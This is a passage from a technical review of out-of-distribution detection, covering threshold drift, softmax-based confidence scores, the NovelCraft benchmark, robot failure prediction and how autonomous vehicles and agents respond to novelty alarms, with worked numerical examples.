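|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 33.6% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 26.4% | 14.1% |
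| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 35.2% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 16.1% | 5.0% |
| House numbers | 89.9% | 40.4% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 18.3% | 5.0% |

On TinyImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC but misses three times as many novel images, so AUTC cannot replace error rates at a stated threshold.

With a single threshold and a 5% false alarm rate, ODIN misses between 4% and 51% of novel images, depending on what they show. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set a stricter threshold using CIFAR-100 as a sample of novel images. This cut the misses on house numbers to 17.0% but raised the false alarm rate to 19.6%.

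This variation doesn't show in some benchmark figures because they use a new threshold for each novel dataset, which no plant could do in advance. FPR@95 is one such figure when novel inputs are the positive class.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold set on known data controls the false alarm rate only if later known inputs score like the ones used to set it. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this in 96 settings, each combining a network with known and novel images, text or documents. The novelty score was the distance to stored examples of known inputs. Thresholds set on the training data to give 10% false alarms gave an average of 19.4% on new data from the same classes. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave 10.0%, so a plant should at least set its threshold on items that the classifier has not trained on.

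A detector could instead keep adapting to the unlabelled items it sees, and some published detectors do this by storing examples. One type keeps a collection of supposedly novel items and adds the most novel-looking fraction of every batch. If a batch contains only ordinary cans, the detector still has to add some of them. Similar cans then look more novel, so it adds more. Balachandran calls this self-poisoning.

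A simple model predicts where the process ends. Let $\rho$ be the share of the collection that is really known items. Balachandran found that the chance of the next addition being wrong was very close to a straight line, $a + b\rho$, with $a$ about 0.05 and $b$ about 0.945. The share stops changing when additions are wrong as often as the collection already is:

$$\rho^* = a + b\rho^* \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b} = \frac{0.05}{0.055} \approx 0.91$$

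An initial error rate of 5% thus grows until about 90% of the "novel" collection is ordinary. With weaker feedback, such as $b = 0.5$, the ordinary share would level off at 10%. In streams where novel items made up at most 10% of the total and arrived in bursts, the measured ordinary share exceeded 90%, and AUROC averaged 16.3 points lower than for the same detector left unchanged. In a repeat with new random seeds, it was 11.4 points lower.

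Balachandran's remedy is to judge each candidate only against a fixed set of known examples. In the main tests, this kept the share of wrong additions at or below about 11%, but detection was still no better than it would have been if the stored examples had been left alone.

Resetting the threshold is a separate kind of adaptation, and it worked better. Suppose at most 5% of the stream is novel and the plant will tolerate false alarms on 10% of known items. It can flag the highest-scoring 9.5% of all recent items, because even if all of those were known, they would be at most 9.5/95, or 10%, of the known items. Balachandran's version estimates the novel share from the stream and adds a safety margin. In all 1,695 test runs where the old threshold had clearly drifted, it kept false alarms below the 10% limit, with an average of 4.2%, but it typically caught only 67% as many novel items as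 an ideal threshold would have.

Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a change in known items can look exactly like novel items arriving. Suppose 145 of the last 1,000 items scored above the old threshold, when the plant expected 100. All 1,000 items may be known, with a failing lamp raising their scores. Or the lamp may be fine and 50 items may be novel, so the 145 are those 50 plus the usual 10% of the 950 known items. If the novel items' scores are spread like those of the 95 known items, the two situations can produce identical scores.

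A rule that uses only the scores must treat both cases the same way. To stay within the 10% limit if the lamp is failing, it can flag only 100 of the 145 items. If the lamp is fine, those 100 contain 69% of the novel items. Balachandran proved that this ceiling applies to every method that works without labels. Someone who inspected the 145 items could quickly tell which case it was, since about a third would be novel if the lamp is fine and none if it is failing.

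### Novelty is not the same as error

An alarm can correctly detect novelty even when the prediction is right and should be kept. For example, the classifier often labels a familiar item correctly under poor lighting. It always mislabels a new kind of object, but it also mislabels some ordinary items, and those mistakes may not raise an alarm.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how well novelty detection identifies wrong predictions. They ran two network designs through 27 tests each, for 54 scenarios. Each test mixed ordinary images with new classes, with altered images of known classes (brightened, blurred or pixelated), or with images altered deliberately to fool the network. They then used the true labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector and measured how well it caught the network's errors. In the 18 scenarios with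 new classes, its precision was always 100%, but its median recall was below 93% because a perfect novelty detector accepts every ordinary image, including those the network misclassifies. In the other scenarios, recall was lower still, and precision fell because the detector also rejected altered images that the network had classified correctly.

A detector can raise alarms on many images that the network classifies correctly. One CIFAR-10 network was right on 93.7% of the original images and on 80.4% after moderate brightening. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct predictions for every error.

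Recall near 93% also overstates how many errors a detector would catch when novel inputs are rare, because recall depends on how many novel inputs the test contains. If 1% of the items on a belt are novel and the classifier misreads 2% of the known ones, 10,000 items produce 100 errors on novel items and 198 on known ones. Even a perfect novelty detector would catch only 34% of those errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, including MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, and found that the ranking changed when the task was to catch errors. For five of the six, they used the threshold that worked best on the labelled test data, which overstates how well those five perform.

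*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical comparison, based on landing aircraft by camera. It tests three monitors on a network trained to find the runway in synthetic images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range, the second checks the image for unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges, and the third checks for unusual logits inside the network. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. The table gives shares of all images.

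| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's logits | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The appearance monitor rejected 19.1% of the images, and the network was wrong on 21% of those. Rejecting images at random would have done almost as well. The network was wrong on 38% of the images the logit monitor rejected. Under heavy added noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The appearance monitor rejected all of them, while the logit monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. Monitoring the input catches different failures from monitoring the network, but using every monitor also rejected correct outputs on nearly a third of all images.

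### Why a worse novelty score can be a better guide to trust

Selective classification is the task of deciding which predictions to accept. As *ShiftGuard* (2026) recounts, Chow characterised the trade-off between making errors and rejecting inputs. If a wrong prediction costs $c_E$ and handing the item to a person costs $c_R$, the classifier should hand it over when

$$1 - \max_i p_i > \frac{c_R}{c_E}$$

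For known inputs, MSP is the right score to use here if the classifier is well calibrated, because one minus the MSP is then the probability that the prediction is wrong. If having a person check a prediction costs a tenth as much as an error, the classifier should accept predictions with an MSP of at least 90%.

Novel inputs complicate this by adding a third group to the known inputs the classifier gets right and the known inputs it gets wrong. A novelty detector should flag only the novel inputs and accept misclassified known inputs, but a selective classifier should reject both, as three invented items show.

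| Item | Logits (metal, glass, paper) | MSP score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, correctly called metal | 8, 1, 0 | −0.999 | −8.00 |
| Glass jar with a metal lid, wrongly called metal | 8.2, 8, 0 | −0.550 | −8.80 |
| Battery, called metal | 3, 1, 0 | −0.844 | −3.17 |

Energy correctly ranks the battery as the most novel item, while MSP wrongly ranks the jar first. But an MSP threshold of −0.9 accepts the can and rejects the jar and the battery, which are both misclassified. No energy threshold can do that, because the jar has the lowest energy of the three, so any threshold that rejects the jar also rejects the can.

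*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) reports this pattern in a real classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. With iNaturalist as the novel data, energy was a better novelty detector than MSP, but it was no better at separating novel images from correctly classified ones (AUROC of 94.1%, against 94.2% for MSP). Its advantage came from scoring misclassified known images more like correctly classified ones. This also made it much worse at catching errors on known images (AUROC of 82.1%, against 90.4% for MSP).

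### Softmax confidence across many kinds of failure

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest comparison of this kind, the FD-Shifts benchmark, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. The benchmark covers photographs, wildlife camera images, tissue samples and house numbers. Its inputs include ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. It measures the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds, so making fewer errors overall also improves a classifier's result.

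MSP, either from a single pass or averaged using dropout, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. No other method, including three designed specifically to predict errors or novelty, beat it across the whole range. The table gives results for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. Lower values are better.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0% | 8.8% |
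| Corrupted | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 31.2% | 31.8% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 32.1% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 53.3% | 54.4% |

Logit and distance scores did best overall on unrelated new classes, but they mostly lost this advantage when the new classes resembled the known ones. Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified known images from the new-class tests, so those results measure only how well a score separates novel images from correct predictions. "Best overall" therefore means best across a range in which new classes are only one source of failure. A plant operator worried mainly about batteries might reasonably weigh the results differently.

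The same study found a fault in how most people compute MSP. Computers usually store probabilities in a 32-bit format, which rounds anything very close to 1 to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the top logit leads by about 17. The rounding affected 82% of a vision transformer's outputs on CIFAR-10, so those images all tied as the most familiar. Switching to a 64-bit format raised the AUROC for catching errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some published comparisons may have underrated MSP for this reason alone.

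### Rejecting errors and novel inputs together

Xia and Bouganis tried to keep MSP's ability to catch errors while improving its detection of novel inputs. Their method, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), multiplies the doubt in the softmax output by a factor based on a second signal $S$, such as the total size of the activations, which tends to be lower for novel inputs:

$$\text{SIRC} = (1 - \text{MSP}) \left(1 + e^{-(S - a)/\sigma}\right)$$

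Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $S$ on known data, and $a$ is three standard deviations below its mean. For a typical known input the factor is 1.05, so SIRC ranks inputs almost exactly as MSP does. For an input six standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 21, and an MSP of 99% gives the same SIRC score as an MSP of 80% on a typical input.

When the score included a second signal, which measures how far the activations stray from their usual directions, the average AUROC for separating novel images from correct predictions rose from 91.0% to 92.6%. Performance at catching errors fell by less than 0.2 points. The second signal was poor by itself (58.5%), but it enters the score as a factor that stays near 1 when the signal carries no information, so it does little harm in those cases.

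Narasimhan and colleagues worked out what the ideal rule would be. It adds the two kinds of doubt instead of multiplying them, and rejects an input when

$$(1 - c_k - c_n)\left(1 - \max_i p_i\right) + c_n\,\frac{f_{\text{novel}}(x)}{f_{\text{known}}(x)} > c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the cost of rejecting a known input and $c_n$ the cost of accepting a novel one, both adjusted for how common novel inputs are. With no penalty for accepting novel inputs ($c_n = 0$), this becomes Chow's rule. With no penalty for errors on known inputs ($c_k + c_n = 1$), it becomes pure novelty detection. In between, two modest doubts can add up to a rejection. Take $c_k = 0.1$ and $c_n = 0.3$. An MSP of 95% contributes 0.03, and an input 0.3 times as common among novel inputs as among known ones contributes 0.09. Neither exceeds 0.1, but their sum does.

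The ratio of frequencies is hard to estimate because doing so requires knowing something about novel inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues tried two existing novelty signals as stand-ins for it. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, one of their estimators had the best combined score in every test. On ImageNet, the version using the size of a network's activations did worse than plain MSP on all eight novel datasets. The other stand-in gave the best result on five but did worse than MSP on three. SIRC with the same signal beat or nearly matched MSP on all eight, so it was the safer choice there even though its formula is theoretically inferior.

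The ratio can also be learned from unlabelled data collected in use, which mixes known and novel inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues tested this approach, and *SCOD* (2024) uses the same setup. Learning from the mixture often worked best when it contained the same kind of novelty as the test data, but when the kinds differed, the estimators that used only known data often did better.

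## How did classifier scores do on what an agent sees in a changing game world?

Most of the image tests so far used photographs of a single, well-framed object. An agent sees cluttered scenes, where a new object may be small, half hidden or off to one side. NovelCraft, a Minecraft dataset from Feeney and colleagues, tests detectors on scenes like these.

The agent in the game has to build a pogo stick. It breaks trees for wood, makes planks, sticks and a tree tap, collects rubber from another tree, and assembles the parts at a workbench. The whole task takes about 60 actions. After each action, the game records a 256 × 256 pixel image and a text file called the symbolic state, which lists every object in the world, including those out of view. The agent plans from the text file alone. The detectors ran on the recordings afterwards, so their alarms never affected the agent's play.

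The five known classes are versions of the game: the standard one, one with fences blocking the trees, and three with an extra type of object. The test adds 44 new versions. Most contain an object that doesn't affect the task, such as TNT or a jukebox, but one has a new species of tree that the agent can harvest more efficiently.

Many frames from a novel episode don't show the novel object. To label the frames, Feeney and colleagues rebuilt each view in 3D software from the text file and measured how much of the image the object covered. They discarded frames where it covered less than 1% of the pixels, equivalent to a square about 26 pixels wide. An average novel test episode had 48 frames, of which they kept eight. This filter avoids doubtful labels but also removes the hardest cases. It left 3,530 novel and 890 known frames, which Feeney and colleagues weighted so that novel frames counted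 for 25% of the total, roughly their share of a typical novel episode.

### Five detectors on single frames

Two of the five detectors, ODIN and an ensemble of five networks, use softmax scores. Both use VGG-16, an older image network, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the known classes. NDCC fine-tunes the same kind of network so that each class's activations form a bell-shaped cluster, then measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around the activations of known frames. The autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild small patches of known frames, and its novelty score is the rebuilding error.

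| Detector | AUROC | AUPR | Known frames accepted when catching 95% of novel ones | Precision at that threshold | Novel frames caught at 80% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | 74.5% | 47.6% | 9.3% | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| ODIN | 70.5% | 38.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.1% |
| Autoencoder | 68.9% | 43.6% | 22.0% | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| One-class SVM | 58.4% | 29.8% | 9.7% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Softmax ensemble | 55.4% | 62.1% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 2.9% |

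ODIN came second by AUROC and the ensemble came last. The way the known classes are defined is a more likely cause than a poor classifier, since VGG-16 was 96.9% accurate on known validation frames, compared with 78.5% for NDCC. A frame counts as standard if it contains neither a fence nor one of the three known extra objects, so a network can learn to detect those four things and classify a frame as standard when it finds none. Such a network would confidently classify a frame with a jukebox in it as standard. In the dataset's separate test of grouping images into classes, many of the new objects ended up in the standard group, which fits this explanation.

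ODIN worked best on the validation frames with no change to the input and a temperature of 1,000, so the tuned version was MSP at a high temperature. This may explain much of its 15-point lead over the ensemble, because a high temperature keeps apart outputs that ordinary softmax squeezes towards 100%.

When the threshold had to catch 95% of novel frames, both softmax methods flagged every frame in the test, so their precision was 25%, the share of test frames that were novel. The ensemble probably did this because of the rounding fault that Jaeger and colleagues found in MSP. Its networks trained for 1,000 passes through the data, so many frames may have tied at exactly 100% confidence. If more than 5% of the novel frames had that score, catching 95% would require flagging every frame.

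Feeney and colleagues describe ODIN's precision as better than NDCC's at recall above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with ODIN accepting no known frames at the 95% setting. With less training data, ODIN accepted 40.6% of known frames at the same setting, even though its AUROC was lower (65.5%). A threshold this strict depends on the few novel frames that look most familiar, so ODIN's score of zero may not be a good measure of how it ranked the other frames.

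The autoencoder did best at this setting but was still far from usable. Out of 1,000 frames, it would catch 238 of the 250 novel ones but also flag 585 of the 750 known ones as novel.

Requiring 80% precision made every detector miss nearly all the novel frames. The ensemble caught about 100 of the 3,530, with one false alarm, and ODIN caught four. Only about ten frames separate the top three detectors, so their order means little. Because of the weighting and the small number of known frames in the test, each false alarm has to be offset by about 48 correct detections.

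### Why the worst AUROC came with the best AUPR

The ensemble's AUPR of 62.1% looks like a reason to prefer it, and the score does partly reflect relatively good performance at low false alarm rates. AUROC and AUPR can rank two detectors differently when their curves cross, and *Resolving power* (2023) notes that AUPR then favours the one that does better at those low rates.

But that can't account for 62.1%. According to Feeney and colleagues, the one-class SVM had better precision than the ensemble at every recall above 10%. The total area under the SVM's precision-recall curve is 29.8%, and recall up to 10% can add at most 10 points to the ensemble's area, so the ensemble's area should be below 40%.

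The extra area probably comes from drawing a straight line across the tied scores. For example, if five of 100 novel frames get the highest scores and the other 95 tie with all 300 known frames, the precision-recall curve has only two measured points, 100% precision at 5% recall and 25% precision at full recall. A straight line between them gives an area of 64%. But the detector can't reach the precision that line implies, such as 60% at about half recall, because any threshold flags either all the tied frames or none of them. Breaking the ties at random gives about 32%, and using steps instead of a line, as in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, gives 29%. The AUROC in this example is 52.5%. A line from 100% precision at zero recall to 25% at full recall has an area of 62.5%, very close to the ensemble's figure.

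In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) ran ten popular tools on the same set of predictions about blood cells and got six different areas under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. Drawing straight lines across tied scores generally gave the highest values.

NDCC also did better in another setup than the table shows. All the table's results come from networks trained on 125,636 extra frames of the standard game, which made the known classes very unequal in size. When trained on the original 7,037 frames, NDCC had an AUROC of 80.6% and accepted 47.3% of known frames while catching 95% of novel ones, which is better than any result in the table.

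### How soon does the alarm come?

An agent sees a sequence of frames, so it can raise an alarm as soon as one looks strange enough. If the alarm comes late, the agent has little of the task left in which to act differently. For example, if some trees give no rubber, the agent should break those for wood and save the others for the tap, but that only helps if it finds out before it has broken the trees that do give rubber.

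Feeney and colleagues therefore also scored whole episodes, using the highest frame score in each. They kept only the novelties that affect play, which were the fences, the new tree, a character that helps the agent and one that hinders it. They also hid the names of new objects in the text file, since an unfamiliar name would have revealed the novelty.

None of these tests used softmax scores, because the training episodes all came from the standard game and there were no classes for a classifier to tell apart. The visual detector was the autoencoder. The symbolic detector predicted the next state from the previous two or five states and used the size of its error as the novelty score. The combined detector rescaled both scores and added them. The table shows the five-state versions. Delay is the average number of frames from the start of a novel episode to the alarm.

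| Detector | AUROC | Delay when catching 95% of novel episodes | Novel episodes caught at 95% precision | Delay at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 81.6% | 5.3 | 66.5% | 14.4 |
| Symbolic | 81.5% | 10.2 | 5.0% | 32.9 |
| Combined | 85.2% | 6.9 | 75.1% | 12.7 |

Combining images with symbolic state improved AUROC by about 4 points and detected more novel episodes at 95% precision. The published figures imply that about 85% of the test episodes were novel, so 95% precision is only about 10 points better than flagging every episode. The combined detector still raised a false alarm in 22% of normal episodes.

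The shortest delays are also partly misleading. The combined detector also flagged about two thirds of normal episodes at the threshold that caught 95% of novel ones. Some of its early alarms in novel episodes may therefore have been false alarms, raised before the agent had seen anything new.

Counting from the moment when the novelty first becomes observable is a fairer measure. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, did this for agents in several games and simulated robots. Their agents have a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see next. The model summarises the current image $x$ as a code $z$, using a memory $h$ of what came before. With $h_0$ for an empty memory and $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the detector raises an alarm when

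$$D\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)\big] > D\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)\big] - D\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)\big]$$

The left side is the surprise, or how far the image moves the code from what memory predicted. The right side is a limit calculated for each image, so nobody has to choose a threshold. It equals the error of a guess made with neither memory nor image, minus the error of a guess made from the image alone. If the surprise is 2 and the two errors are 10 and 4, the limit is 6 and there is no alarm. If a novelty raises the surprise to 9 and the errors to 11 and 7, the limit drops to 4 and there is an alarm.

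This detector's false alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. It detected invisible cars in the Atari game Freeway almost immediately, but took 46 steps to detect altered gravity in Seaquest and 113 to detect heavier damping in a simulated four-legged robot. Its AUROC for the damping change was only 51%.

Novelty detection also depends on where the agent has been. In one small grid world, an agent had always walked through a door from left to right, so the detector flagged the back of the door as novel, although it had been there throughout training. Training from both sides of the door raised detection accuracy from 49% to 91%.

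### Scores from the agent's own action probabilities

Many agents already contain a softmax in their policy, the part that chooses actions. The softmax gives each possible action a probability, and the entropy of those probabilities can serve as a novelty score, with actions in place of classes.

*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) tested policy entropy as a novelty score in CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. The researchers trained each policy on four levels and used scenes from newly generated levels as novel inputs. Detection got worse during training, even though entropy fell. They had expected training to lower entropy in familiar scenes and leave it high in new ones. The median AUROC over eight successful policies dropped from 74% after the first training update to 63% at the end, when an autoencoder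 scored 65%. The finished policies ranged from 52% to 76%.

Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network starts with general features of the scene and later concentrates on those that matter for playing well. If so, the policy is least informative about novelty once it is good enough to use. Entropy can also be high in a familiar scene because several actions are equally good. On open ground, for example, a policy may split its probability between running and jumping. A new level may also need no new skill, in which case low entropy is appropriate.

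Other methods, called ensembles, compare the outputs of several networks. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) tested three uncertainty methods on standard training environments with altered physics or images, and ensembles detected the changes best.

More recent work on robots mostly tries to predict failure instead of novelty. OpenVLA, a robot-control model, turns a camera image and an instruction into a series of action tokens, each with its own probabilities. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the entropy of these probabilities as a baseline for detecting failures, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists token entropy among existing approaches.

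*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested a related signal, how much OpenVLA's chosen action varied when the image was jittered slightly, and found it no better than guessing. A black rectangle over part of the image cut OpenVLA's successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 runs. Within failed runs, the variation in action had an AUROC of 49.6% for picking out the steps just before the failure. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 97.2%, but it was tested on the same tasks and starting positions it had trained on. Its AUROC dropped to 68.9% when the camera image was shifted instead of covered by the rectangle, and it raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run with unaltered images.

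Even a good novelty detector would have predicted failure poorly in one set of robot tests. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) changed the lighting, camera angle, layout or other conditions of OpenVLA's tasks and trained a classifier on examples of each change. On tasks the classifier had not trained on, it separated changed from unchanged starting conditions with an AUROC of 94.5%, though it caught only 61% of layout changes. But OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 changed runs, so stopping at every correct alarm would have interrupted more successes than failures.

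### How far the NovelCraft results reach

NovelCraft covers one game, and most of its novelties are new types of object, with few changes to how the game works. Its detection results also come from an older network. The last announcement in its *Project Overview* dates from March 2023, and nobody seems to have published results from testing energy, GEN or a large pretrained model such as DINOv2 on it. Better pretraining improved detection on photographs, so it might help here too.

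## Why does an alarm not tell an agent how to respond?

A novelty score reduces everything unusual about an input to one number, so very different novelties can get the same score. The best response depends on what the novelty is, whether it affects the task and what the agent can do, which the score does not necessarily indicate.

Suppose an agent in a game like NovelCraft's is gathering wood and meets one of three equally likely new things: a jukebox beside the path, an unbreakable fence across it, or a tree that yields more wood than usual. The agent should ignore the jukebox, walk round the fence and harvest the tree. If each gets a score of −0.66, an agent that uses only the score can't tell them apart, so it will respond correctly one time in three on average, whether it always takes the same one of these actions or picks among them at random. It could respond correctly every time if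 it knew which thing had caused the score.

Some mistakes cost more than others. The table gives invented amounts of wood for each action.

| Action | Jukebox | Fence | Better tree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as planned | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Take a detour | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Harvest the new object | 5 | 0 | 16 | 7.0 |
| Stop | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Without knowing the cause, the agent does best by always taking the detour, which brings in 7.3 on average. If it knows the cause, it gets 10, 8 or 16, an average of 11.3. Finding out the cause is therefore worth up to 4 units of wood, and the agent should take a closer look if that costs less. For actions $a$, novelties $n$, a score $s$ and a payoff $U$, the value of knowing the cause is

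$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a,n) \mid s\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,n) \mid s\big]$$

This is never negative. It is zero only if a single action is best for every novelty that can get that score.

Better detection doesn't help the agent choose a response. A detector could score all three objects above every familiar scene, for an AUROC of 100%, and the agent would still be right one time in three. A score that differed between the objects would help. If 60% of the novelties with a certain score were fences, taking a detour at that score would be right 60% of the time. But nothing in a classifier's training pushes fences and trees towards different scores.

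Safety engineers treat the response to an alert as a separate problem from detection. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) states that novelty alerts alone can't determine the consequences of a novel input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review, describes an update strategy that developers have to write in addition to the monitor. The strategy sets out what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix the cause.

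Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that roboticists should judge the whole robot instead of one network inside it. Their example is a delivery drone whose object detector misses unfamiliar objects. Missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar species will probably make no difference, but missing a nearby tree may cause a crash. To tell these cases apart, the drone needs to know how a detector error would affect its flight, which depends on its speed, position and what its other sensors pick up.

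### What the full softmax output adds

A novelty score leaves out which known class the input resembles. The classifier gave the battery on the recycling belt 66% metal, 24% glass and 10% paper, and it might give a ceramic mug 24% metal, 66% glass and 10% paper. MSP, entropy and GEN give the two objects identical scores, but the full set of probabilities shows that the battery looks more like metal and the mug more like glass. The plant could use this difference to send the mug to the reject chute and the battery to an inspector.

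Resemblance is useful when things that look alike also need similar treatment. A driving system trained on cars, bicycles and lorries, but not tractors, will probably rate a tractor as most like a lorry, and it is sensible to give the tractor as much room as a lorry.

A classifier's closest known label misleads an agent when something new looks familiar but needs different treatment. The battery looks most like metal, but it must not go into the shredder as metal does. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) includes a test scenario in which a truck is carrying a traffic light. A classifier could correctly identify the traffic light, but a car should not obey it. The paper's scenarios also count a single flying bird as ordinary for an air taxi and a large swarming flock as an anomaly, even though the two descriptions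 are close in meaning.

The probabilities also leave out much of what the agent needs. A classifier gives a jukebox the same probabilities whether it stands beside the path or blocks it. Someone must also decide which response goes with which pattern of probabilities. Learning this from data would require examples of novel objects paired with the right responses, and a plant that had collected enough batteries for this could train the classifier to recognize batteries as a class instead.

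### When one response is enough

Detection is enough when a single response suits every alarm, and the only remaining decision is where to set the threshold. For example, a photo app can leave any picture it doesn't recognise unlabelled, and little is lost whatever the picture shows. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a household robot could leave unfamiliar objects alone rather than risk dropping them.

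A fixed response can also be useful even if it is rarely the best one. Stopping earns the wood-gathering agent only 3, but it does so every time. If a wrong move could destroy the agent, stopping might be sensible until it had more information.

Moving machines have fewer harmless options. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot always has to choose some action, even when a monitor has flagged its inputs. A drone that lands with impaired vision might come down on a busy road, so even a fallback such as landing needs its own safety check.

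### When the fallback causes the harm

In a 2023 accident in San Francisco, a driverless Cruise car detected a collision but misjudged what kind it was. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its cars had two main responses to a collision. They usually pulled over out of traffic but sometimes stayed where they were, depending on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

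On October 2, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but hit them too. The Cruise car's software detected the collision but classed it as a side impact. After stopping, the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian forward. As the wood example would lead us to expect, the car responded wrongly even though its detector, which looked for collisions rather than novel images, had correctly raised an alarm. Staying put after every collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also have left cars standing in traffic after minor bumps.

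Stopping can do harm too, especially when many vehicles stop at once. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of some Waymo robotaxis stopping before junctions and others stopping in the middle, where cars had to swerve round them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that after an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency routes.

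According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars were already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sometimes sent a request for confirmation first, and the outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came late.

An agent can ask a person what to do, but this works only when few agents ask at once. Suppose 20 staff support a fleet of cars, and each can answer 30 requests an hour, for a total of 600. At 300 requests an hour, every car gets a quick answer. If an outage raises this to 3,000, the queue grows by 2,400 an hour, and after one hour a new request faces a four-hour wait. A novelty that affects a whole city sets off all the cars' alarms together, so the average workload is a poor guide to how many staff are needed. The same event can also cut the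 cars' connection to the staff. Axios reported that one outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

To remedy this, Waymo gave the cars more information about regional outages, the cause of the dark junctions, so that they could cross those junctions more decisively.

The person who responds to an alarm also needs more information than the alarm provides. Flehmig and colleagues propose showing the operator how the agent is handling the flagged input. In their example, an AI system that guards against leaks during hydrogen refuelling receives an unfamiliar pressure reading. The operator sees from the system's written reasoning that it has recognised a possible leak and begun a precaution, and so lets it continue. They have not tested the design, and they acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, that operators can become desensitised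 to alarms, and that the design is unsuitable wherever a decision can't wait.

### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

A fallback that is safe now may be unsafe a second later. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that only moves the robot to places from which it has a safe way out. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action of the plan and then plans again.

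The design starts from a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can remain safe indefinitely without its camera network. For a drone, this could be every state in which it is standing on the ground, except on a road. At each step the controller makes two plans. One pursues the task. The other is a fallback that uses only measurements that stay reliable when the network fails, such as speed. The two plans must satisfy

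$$u_{t|t} = u^{F}_{t|t}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{T+1} \subseteq \mathcal{X}_R$$

where $u_{t|t}$ and $u^F_{t|t}$ are the first actions of the task plan and the fallback, $\mathcal{R}_{T+1}$ contains every state the robot could be in at the end of the fallback, and $\mathcal{X}_R$ is the recovery set. The fallback therefore has to end safely for any wind within known limits and any camera error within a stated bound. Because both plans begin with the same action, the robot has always just taken the first step of a safe fallback. If an alarm comes, it carries out the rest.

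In a simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a drone had to cross a road. Using their controller, the drone kept the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. With a comparison controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed, the drone crash-landed on the road. They gave their controller a perfect alarm, so the result shows the value of planning ahead but not how well the method works when the alarm makes errors.

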